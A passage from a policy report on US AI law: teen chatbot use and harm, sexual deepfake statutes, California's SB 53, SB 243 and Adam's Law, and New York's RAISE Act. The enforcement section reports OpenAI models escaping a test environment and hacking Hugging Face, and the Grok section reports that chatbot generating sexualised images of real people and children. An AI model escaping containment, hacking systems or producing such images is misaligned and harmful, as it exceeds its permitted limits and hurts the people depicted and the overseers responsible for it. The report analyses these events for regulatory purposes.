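Some of the same senators were involved in both debates, which gives some support to the persistence reading. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for powerful models in 2023, led the work on the GUARD Act, and Durbin had attended the hearing at which Altman asked for regulation. But at the later hearing with parents, Blumenthal told them that although the framework he had written with Hawley might cover their cases, the harm they described "demands action on its own as a separate issue". He treated chatbots as a subject for their own bill, and nothing he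 said there suggests that he had given up the broader framework to get one.

### How many minors use companions, and how much harm is there?

For *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 online between 25 September and 9 October 2025, weighting the answers to represent teenagers who live with their parents. Pew found that 64 per cent used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily, according to Courthouse News. Most used them to look for information or do schoolwork. Only 16 per cent had used one for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. But the country has about 21 million people of that age, so 12 per cent is some 2.5 million teenagers.

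Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, produced the much higher figure that dominated the hearing. It found that 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and that about a third relied on them for social interaction or relationships, according to Tech Policy Press. Its figure for companions alone is higher than Pew's figure for all chatbots, so the two surveys must differ in what they counted or whom they reached. People also repeated the figure less precisely. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the senators that three in four teenagers were "already using" companions, which sounds like regular use, and Durbin then referred to three-quarters of "children". Pew's 12 and 16 per cent are more useful for a law on chatbots that act as friends or therapists, because they measure what teenagers do with a chatbot.

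Evidence of harm is more limited. Torney described tests that Common Sense Media ran with Stanford Medicine, in which researchers posed as 14-year-olds on Meta's chatbot. He said that even when their messages plainly referred to suicide, the chatbot offered appropriate help in only about one conversation in five. The tests are good evidence that the safeguards were poor. But because the testers chose the messages, the results do not show how often real teenagers receive such replies or what happens to them afterwards.

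Prinstein argued that time spent with an agreeable chatbot deprives adolescents of practice in handling disagreement, and that the quality of adolescent friendships predicts health and even lifespan decades later. The second claim rests on research about human friendships, and applying it to chatbots is a reasonable inference, but Prinstein said psychologists "need desperately more research" on long-term effects because the technology is so new.

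The lawsuits cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall. Because most teenagers use chatbots, some of those who die by suicide will have used one even if chatbots have no effect on the risk. A teenager may also turn to a chatbot because he is already in distress, which is close to OpenAI's account of the Raine case. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare similar teenagers who did and did not use chatbots, and the lawsuits provide no such comparison. Transcripts can still show that a chatbot responded badly to a particular person in crisis, and a jury might find that the response contributed to that person's death without knowing the overall effect.

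Some sceptics regard the reaction as a moral panic. History partly supports them. According to FIRE, Character Technologies argued in the Garcia case that the First Amendment had defeated similar claims against other media for decades. However, a film or a song does not reply to a child who mentions suicide. The sceptics' criticism is also stronger against some rules than others. A requirement to send users in crisis to a helpline needs only evidence that chatbots often fail to do so, which the Common Sense tests provide. A ban on companions for everyone under 18 assumes that they do more harm than good to young people as a group, which nobody has yet shown.

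### What companies did first

Companies began changing their products before most of the new laws existed, usually just after a lawsuit or a news report. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards in long conversations and easier access to emergency services. It introduced parental controls for ChatGPT at the end of September 2025. Raine had already told the Senate that such controls were the "very, very minimum" and did not address the systemic problem, since a chatbot could still talk to an adult the same way.

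Character.AI went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. It did so the following month. The ban was close to what Garcia had asked Congress to require of every company. It also made it harder for other companies to argue that restricting minors was impossible, a defence Blumenthal said he had heard from technology firms for twenty years. But the ban was voluntary, so it applied only to Character.AI, which could drop it later.

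Character.AI's settlements with the families became public in January 2026. Nearly a week later, the company and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had represented the families, issued a joint statement saying they would keep working together to promote young people's safety, according to ABC 17 News.

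## How do laws on sexual deepfakes fit in?

States began to legislate on sexual deepfakes in 2019, almost five years before Sewell Setzer died. Virginia went first, adding fake images to an existing law against "revenge porn", the publication of someone's intimate pictures without consent. By July 2026, 48 states had laws on sexual deepfakes, while three had frontier safety laws by October. If frontier rules can build on laws about present harms, sexual deepfake laws have had the most time to serve as a basis for them.

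### Why these laws came first

Virginia's method was easy to copy because most states already banned distributing real intimate images without consent, and legislators only had to extend the ban to fakes. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) shows that states chose different remedies. California and Illinois at first only let victims sue, whereas Texas, New York and Minnesota made distributing the fakes a crime. In 2024 alone, 22 states passed 29 such laws.

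The harm was also visible early. Explicit deepfakes date back to at least 2017, and researchers cited by MultiState counted 113,000 uploads to 35 websites in the first nine months of 2023, 54 per cent more than in all of 2022. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that searches for child abuse material, found 3,440 AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024 (CBS News, *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*, 2026). The number of videos found depends on how hard analysts looked, but better searching is unlikely to explain an increase of that size.

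CAID's analysis of state bills, *Deepfakes and the Law*, attributes the success of sexual deepfake laws to identifiable victims and familiar offences such as harassment, and finds that bills requiring new regulatory machinery tend to stall. That would make frontier safety laws harder to pass, because they need officials who can assess safety frameworks and incident reports, though California, New York and Illinois have passed them. CAID's explanation is more useful than its numbers. Its tracker has no deepfake bills from Indiana, Maine or Michigan, although MultiState found that lawmakers in every state introduced a sexual deepfake bill in 2025.

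Free speech was less of an obstacle to laws on sexual deepfakes than to laws on election deepfakes, which states also began to regulate in 2019. Only 33 states have laws on political deepfakes. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election material, having earlier called most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. A fake campaign video may be political satire, which American courts protect strongly, but that defence is much harder to make for a fake nude of a classmate.

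The number of states with laws on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 in January 2025 to 45 that July and 48 a year later, according to Ryan's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026). Only Ohio and New Mexico have no such law, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). In 36 of the 48 states, the laws cover both adults and children, and in the rest they cover only one group.

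Counts of laws on AI-generated child abuse material vary more. Enough Abuse, a campaign group, says 45 states have criminalized AI-generated or other computer-generated material. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) cites a January 2026 count by MultiState of only 28 states, but that count was of bans on creating such material. A state can outlaw possession or distribution without outlawing creation, so both figures may be right.

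### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Punishing the person who posted an image does not remove it from the internet. State laws that order platforms to remove posts conflict with Section 230, a federal law that largely shields websites from liability for what their users publish. In 2025 the same federal judge relied on Section 230 to stop California from enforcing a second election deepfake law against X and Rumble. That law required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes. Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes, so it could impose a removal duty more easily than the states could.

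The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act unanimously in February 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. The criminal provision took effect immediately.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave platforms a year to prepare for its removal requirements. These apply to a "covered platform", which the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) describes as a website or app that serves the public and mainly hosts content from its users. Covered platforms must give people a clear way to report an intimate image published without consent. They must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The requirements exempt broadband and email providers but not non-profits, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

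The FTC enforces the removal duty and can seek fines of up to $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Enforcement began on 19 May 2026, and by the next day the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) advises platforms to give every request a number so victims can track it, and directs complaints to a new website. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) gave instructions to people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours. The agency does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet, so courts have had little chance to interpret the removal duty.

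### Grok and the DEFIANCE Act

The removal duty was months from taking effect when users of the social network X discovered that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs. In eleven days around New Year 2026, they used it to produce an estimated three million sexualised images, or roughly 190 a minute, and about 23,000 of them depicted children, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, published by NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. Mike Masnick writes on his technology blog Techdirt that Musk at first joined in, asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, and later said that people who misused it would "suffer consequences".

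Most deepfake laws assume that one person makes an image and a platform then hosts it. In this case, xAI's own model, Grok, made the images and posted them on X. A duty to remove images on request would have been a poor remedy, because each victim would have had to find and report every picture while other users were asking Grok for more. The obvious alternative was to require xAI to stop Grok from producing them, which is closer to how chatbot laws work.

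Thirty-five attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI. Later in January, Morgan Lewis' *State Attorneys General Escalate Online Platform Scrutiny Over CSAM* (2026) reported that state enforcement, historically centred on prosecuting individuals, was turning to platforms and AI developers. Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology itself, and in July xAI sued to block the law. Individuals were still targets. Police arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse material, and xAI, which was facing lawsuits from victims, sued one of its users. Grok may only have accelerated a change that had already begun, since MultiState, in its preview of the 2026 legislative sessions, expected bills to reach beyond individual creators.

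On 13 January 2026, soon after the scandal, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue for damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives them no such right. Semblen's guide *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) explains that people shown in sexually explicit deepfakes could sue anyone who knowingly made, shared or requested them without consent. Labelling an image as fake would not be a defence. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the images were connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym.

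The timing suggests that Grok helped the bill, but there is no direct evidence that it changed any senator's mind. It is also unclear whether the bill would apply to a company like xAI. A plaintiff would have to show that the defendant knew there was no consent or recklessly ignored that possibility, which is easier to prove against a person who requested a particular image than against a company whose model generates millions of images automatically.

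The House had not voted on the bill by early December, and CAID wrongly says it became law in 2024. On 17 November the celebrity Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol to ask for a vote, as CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Fight for the Future's campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, blames Speaker Mike Johnson for not scheduling one. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed a report that Republican leaders wanted to deny a success to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat who might run for president. Raw Story is a partisan outlet and the sources were anonymous, so this remains an allegation. The bill had sympathetic victims and support from both parties, yet it went almost eleven months without a House vote. A frontier bill may likewise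 stall in the House for reasons unrelated to competition from child safety.

### The free-speech objections

Before the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the bill "threatens free expression, user privacy, and due process", according to Pluribus News. The Act gives platforms a reason to remove too much. They risk a fine if they wrongly keep an image up, but are not liable if they remove a lawful one in good faith, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. Someone could therefore use a false request to suppress a legitimate picture, and the platform would have little reason to investigate.

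Pluribus News also reported Public Citizen's reply that deepfake laws establish what society will not accept and give victims a way to seek redress. This is a good reason to have such laws, but it doesn't address the worry about excessive removal. A better answer is that the Act covers only intimate images and requires people who ask for removal to give their contact details. How often platforms remove lawful images is an empirical question, and the FTC's complaint site will not settle it because it invites complaints about images that stay up.

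The DEFIANCE Act avoids much of this problem by letting victims sue the people responsible instead of giving platforms a deadline. Fight for the Future, which campaigns against online censorship, supports the bill because it considers the wording specific enough to protect speech.

Bans on wholly synthetic child abuse material are more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography because such images were not "intrinsically related" to the abuse of children, according to States Newsroom. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated material in which "no real child appears", according to YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026). But the judges urged the Supreme Court to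 change the law.

Enough Abuse argues that even wholly synthetic images harm children, because abusers use them for grooming and blackmail. It also points out that some AI images incorporate social media photographs of real children. Laws against those images are easier to defend in court because the images have an identifiable victim. The 45 state laws the group counts may therefore be only partly enforceable.

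Minnesota's ban raises a different objection because it targets a technology rather than particular images. Masnick thinks people should shun both nudification apps and Grok, but he argues on Techdirt that the law is far too broad and plainly unconstitutional. If the court agrees, legislators who want to control what an AI model can produce will have to write much more precise laws. A frontier safety law is less vulnerable to this objection because it does not ban categories of output.

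### What frontier rules could take from them

Most deepfake laws punish a person for misusing a tool, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act also sets out what platforms must do after a complaint. Chatbot laws instead regulate the design of a product, such as how it responds to a child who mentions suicide. Frontier safety laws regulate how developers manage dangers that may never materialise.

Laws on deepfakes, chatbots and frontier models also require different kinds of proof. In a deepfake case, a prosecutor needs an image, a person who did not consent and evidence of who published it. Officials can test a chatbot by talking to it. To enforce a frontier law, they may have to judge whether a company's precautions against a biological attack match what it promised, possibly without any incident to examine. FTC staff learn little about judging such precautions by checking whether a platform removed an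 image within 48 hours. The TAKE IT DOWN Act created no body to evaluate models and does not require developers to report on them.

There is little sign of borrowed wording either. Both the Act and California's SB 1047 gave companies a deadline in hours, but SB 1047 came first. The removal duty has instead spread to other deepfakes. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would make platforms take down deepfakes of people who had not licensed their likeness, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

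The TAKE IT DOWN Act offers one precedent for frontier AI rules, because Congress regulated a use of AI nationally without overriding the states. The act leaves state laws on AI-generated intimate images in force, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*. But supporters of preemption can reply that companies can follow 50 different bans on abusive images much more easily than 50 different sets of rules on how to develop a model.

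State attorneys general may be a more practical link. Many of them gained experience confronting an AI developer together over Grok, and eight states have since sued OpenAI, partly over rogue agents. The same offices could enforce frontier AI laws, although they would still need technical experts.

Opponents of frontier rules have also used deepfake laws as an argument against them, as Andrew Ng did in opposing SB 1047. But California and New York both passed laws on sexual deepfakes years before they adopted frontier laws in 2025, so they still saw a need for further AI regulation. Forty-five other states have a deepfake law but no frontier law, so having a deepfake law cannot explain why only three states went on to regulate frontier models.

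## What did California's two laws of 2025 do?

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier safety law, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. On 13 October he signed SB 243, a companion chatbot bill from the same session that became the state's first chatbot law. Hours later, as Newsday reported, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have done the most to restrict the chatbots companies offer to children. This suggests that child safety was not displacing catastrophic risk in California, since the frontier bill would then have been the most likely of the three to fail.

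### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the 2024 veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener already had a new bill under way, SB 53, but it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The experts stressed transparency and reporting, and in July Wiener rewrote SB 53 to include their findings. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report may have encouraged him to try again.

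The report's approach was "trust but verify". According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, this approach starts from a dilemma about evidence. If legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may be exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, but makes them disclose what they are doing and gives officials some means of checking it. One purpose of the law is to produce evidence that could support later, perhaps stricter, laws.

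This approach left out the most demanding parts of SB 1047. SB 53 does not forbid releasing a dangerous model, and it requires neither a shutdown mechanism nor an outside audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "very light-touch". Amendments softened it further. According to a California Legislature analysis, developers now give the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they use only internally, instead of making those assessments public.

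The Senate passed the early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. It approved the final text by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). That was very close to SB 1047's last Senate vote of 30 to 9. Senators were thus about as willing to regulate frontier models in 2025, when they also had chatbot bills to consider, as they had been a year earlier, and the main change was that the governor signed SB 53.

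### What each law requires

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties. A developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, send its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

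The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The definition also covers harm when a catastrophic risk materialises, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California. It defines these chatbots by what they can do, so it probably covers some general assistants as well as apps sold as companions, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants are exempt. Every operator must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human. When an operator knows that a user is a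 minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.

These extra duties apply only to users the company knows are minors, and a company that never asks users their age will know of fewer minors. SB 53 doesn't have a similar weakness, because a developer almost certainly knows how much computation it has bought.

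| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Anyone offering a companion chatbot to users in California |
| What triggers a duty | Releasing a frontier model, using one internally, or a critical safety incident | Offering the chatbot, a user who might take it for a person, a user who mentions suicide, or knowledge that a user is a minor |
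| What the company publishes | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Its protocol on suicide and self-harm |
| What it reports to the state | Incidents within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; summaries of risks from internal use | From July 2027, annual figures on referrals to crisis services |
| Who may sue | The attorney general; employees may sue over retaliation | People injured by a violation |
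| Money at stake | Up to $1 million per violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |

SB 243 lets injured people sue, which may make it more costly for companies than its short list of duties suggests. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* noted that this provision had drawn attention because the damages could be significant. SB 53 gives members of the public no such right, so its effect depends on how willing one office is to enforce it.

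### The narrowing of SB 243 and the veto of AB 1064

State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat, wrote a much stronger version of SB 243 than the one that passed. In July 2025, the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against techniques that keep people talking by manipulating their emotions (California Legislature, 2025). Operators would also have had to tell every user, before any conversation began, that the chatbot was artificial. In the text of 4 September, the bill required this disclosure only where a user might be misled, and some duties applied only to users known to be minors (California Legislature, 2025).

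The Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" SB 243, according to the final analysis by the California Legislature (2025). They exempted certain products, removed third-party audits and delayed the start date. An industry group eventually backed the bill, while Common Sense Media, the campaign group whose survey had featured in the Senate hearing, withdrew its support. The Assembly then passed the bill by 59 to 1 and the Senate passed it by 33 to 3, according to GovBuddy (2025).

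Common Sense Media preferred AB 1064, which it had sponsored. The bill, written by Democratic Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations, Tech Policy Press reported. Adam Raine's parents were among those who urged Newsom to sign it, according to Wolffe's *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*.

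The dispute was largely about the words "not foreseeably capable". AB 1064 made safety a condition of offering the product to children at all, whereas a duty to take reasonable precautions lets a careful company sell an imperfect product. A language model can produce a vast range of replies, and users are good at finding the bad ones, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that no general chatbot could qualify. Supporters could answer that "foreseeably" limits the test to failures a company ought to anticipate, and that a product which foreseeably encourages children to harm themselves should not be sold to them.

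Newsom took the first view. In his veto message, he warned that such broad restrictions could unintentionally amount to "a total ban" on minors using these chatbots. He added, "We cannot prepare our youth for a future where AI is ubiquitous" by keeping them from using it. On 19 September, an industry coalition led by the trade association CCIA (2025) had asked him to veto the bill, arguing that its definitions were vague and its standards for what companies should know about their users were unreasonable. Other critics said the bill would have made companies and regulators judge factual accuracy, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

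Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The lobbying was real, but the governor's objection to the wording was also serious. Later that month Character.AI, one of the best-known companion chatbot companies, announced that it would bar minors from open-ended conversations. This was close to the ban Newsom feared, and it happened without AB 1064.

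### Why the frontier bill passed and the strict children's bill failed

Passing a chatbot bill did no obvious harm to SB 53, the frontier AI bill, and this may be because the bills had separate supporters and never competed. In California, a bill's "sponsor" is often an outside group that promotes it or helps to write it. The California Legislature (2025) analysis of SB 53 lists Economic Security California Action and Encode among its sponsors, while SB 243 had no outside sponsor and AB 1064 had Common Sense Media. These differences support the explanation for 2025, but they don't explain why Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

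The strength of a bill's obligations explains Newsom's choices better than its subject does. Over two years he decided on two frontier bills and two chatbot bills, and on each subject he vetoed the more demanding one (SB 1047 and AB 1064) and signed the milder one. Four bills are a small sample, and it is easier to call a bill strict once the governor has vetoed it. But the committee's "light-touch" and the Assembly's "significantly narrow" both date from before he decided.

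Newsom may also have wanted to balance protecting the public with keeping the AI industry in California. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the phrase "well-balanced AI policies" from his statement on signing the bill. This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one, because a governor seeking balance would also sign mild bills and veto strict ones. A cruder version, in which he traded catastrophic risk against child safety, has little support. He signed SB 53 two weeks before he acted on the chatbot bills, and his stated reason for vetoing AB 1064 concerned its effect on young users.

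The legislature had time for both bills. The Senate gave final approval to SB 243 on 11 September and to SB 53 two days later. SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, but that was because of Newsom's veto and the experts' report. California in 2025 is therefore fairly strong evidence that child safety did not displace catastrophic risk as a policy concern. It is weaker evidence that child safety helped SB 53, since that bill had its own sponsors and history.

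The governor did present the laws together. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) described the frontier law as a way to "enhance online safety". In October the California Governor's Office (2025) listed it beside SB 243 and bills on age verification and data brokers. Voters may have found this framing easier to follow than talk of biological weapons. But SB 53 places no duties on developers concerning children, so child safety affected how the governor's office described the law but not what the law contains.

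### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

In his veto message, Newsom promised to develop a children's bill for 2026 that would build on SB 243. Common Sense Media had meanwhile proposed a ballot measure, the California Kids AI Safety Act. Californians can put a proposed law on the ballot by petition, and the governor cannot veto it if voters pass it. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* described the act as a package of more aggressive requirements that had failed in the legislature. OpenAI then filed a rival measure. In January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals, but they later withdrew the joint measure and the subject went back to the legislature.

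A ballot measure can influence a bill even if it never reaches a vote. Legislators usually cannot amend a voter-approved law unless the law itself allows it, so they and the companies have a reason to agree on a bill beforehand. It is hard to tell how much this measure contributed, because Newsom had already promised a bill.

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 1119, and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks introduced a companion bill, AB 2023. Bauer-Kahan and Wicks later joined SB 1119 as authors, so the people behind the two competing bills of 2025 were now working on the same text. *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office, reported that SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. AB 2023 was still before the Senate in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary (2026). It is less clear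 whether AB 2023 became law separately, but there was little need for it once Wicks had joined SB 1119.

Adam's Law closes the gap left by the word "knows". An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that excludes minors need only check ages and publish a description of how it does so. One that admits minors has a long list of duties, set out in the statute, which is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

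Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess the risk of physical, financial or severe psychological harm to children, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it finds and publish a child safety policy. By default, a child can use the operator's companion chatbots for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, without push notifications or memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or using excessive flattery, among other things.

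For a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the statute lets the operator choose between notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's and giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The operator must also try to tell a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, described a stricter rule, reporting that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

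Independent auditors will check compliance. An operator must complete its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first offers a chatbot to the public if that is later, and another every two years after that. It must also complete an audit before releasing a major change that increases the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. An earlier draft would have required annual audits, according to a California Legislature (2026) analysis. The final text contains two versions of the audit rules, one of which applies only if another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by the start of 2027. That version omits the requirements on auditors' independence and competence, presumably because AB 1405 would supply them.

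Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 200 children could cost $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over breaches of the rules on crisis response, default settings and harmful replies, but not over a missing audit.

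The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. It also deletes SB 243's three special duties towards known minors and sets no later date for that deletion. On its face, this leaves a six-month gap between the end of those duties and the start of their replacements. The general duties on disclosure and suicide remain in force throughout.

Newsom signed Adam's Law even though it was demanding, so the strength of a bill's obligations can't fully explain his decisions in 2025. Their form seems to have mattered too. Adam's Law covers several of the harms that AB 1064 targeted, but it requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against them, not to show that their chatbots are incapable of causing them. OpenAI supported the new law, saying it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". Support from a leading company probably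 made the bill easier to sign, although Newsom had signed SB 53 despite what *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes as OpenAI's opposition.

The 2026 law also supports the persistence reading more than the laws of 2025 did. Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, backed SB 1119 at an early stage, while the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed it. The law uses methods that SB 1047 would have imposed on frontier developers: assessing risks before release, publishing a plan and submitting to outside audits. These methods are common in other regulation, so the drafters may not have taken them from frontier bills. It is still odd that California will require independent audits of companion chatbots used by children when SB 53 requires none for models that might contribute to a catastrophe.

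### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. SB 53 makes such commitments legally binding (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed the allegation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a second allegation the group made in September, that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control.

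These accusations point to a difficulty in the design of SB 53, which may reward vague promises because detailed ones give critics more to hold a company to. Officials can counter this by insisting on detail. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail required in the frameworks as one of the main choices California still faces.

SB 53 faced a more serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener told the reporter that Newsom should have accepted his original bill, SB 1047. He had a point, at least about reporting, because that bill's definition of a safety incident included a covered model acting on its own in a way that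 demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. At the end of September, he announced that he had subpoenaed documents from OpenAI and that his office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit accuses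 the company of creating a public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that interferes with the rights of the general public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) does not mention SB 53 in its account of the suit. If the case rests on general law, a state can pursue a frontier developer without a frontier safety law. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and withheld the full list of incidents it knew about. A frontier safety law with a wider reporting duty would have given the state much of that information without a subpoena.

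SB 243 has had less chance to be used in court. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, whose deaths are the best known, died before it took effect, so their families had to rely on older negligence and defective-product law.

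## How did New York's RAISE Act survive?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a frontier safety bill, on 12 June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan and Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn, sponsored it. The bill was much stricter than SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators rewrote it. The resulting law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly copies SB 53, with some additions.

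### The bill of June 2025

The Assembly version dates from 5 March 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, and Gounardes filed the Senate version three weeks later. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits before the vote. The Senate then passed the bill almost unanimously, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

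As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The bill also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Without that clause, a large developer could have avoided the bill's requirements by releasing a cheap copy of a dangerous model.

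The bill's strongest provision banned a developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. If a person had misused the model, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. The ban would therefore have been hard to enforce, because a company whose model had helped a terrorist could have argued that such misuse was possible but not probable.

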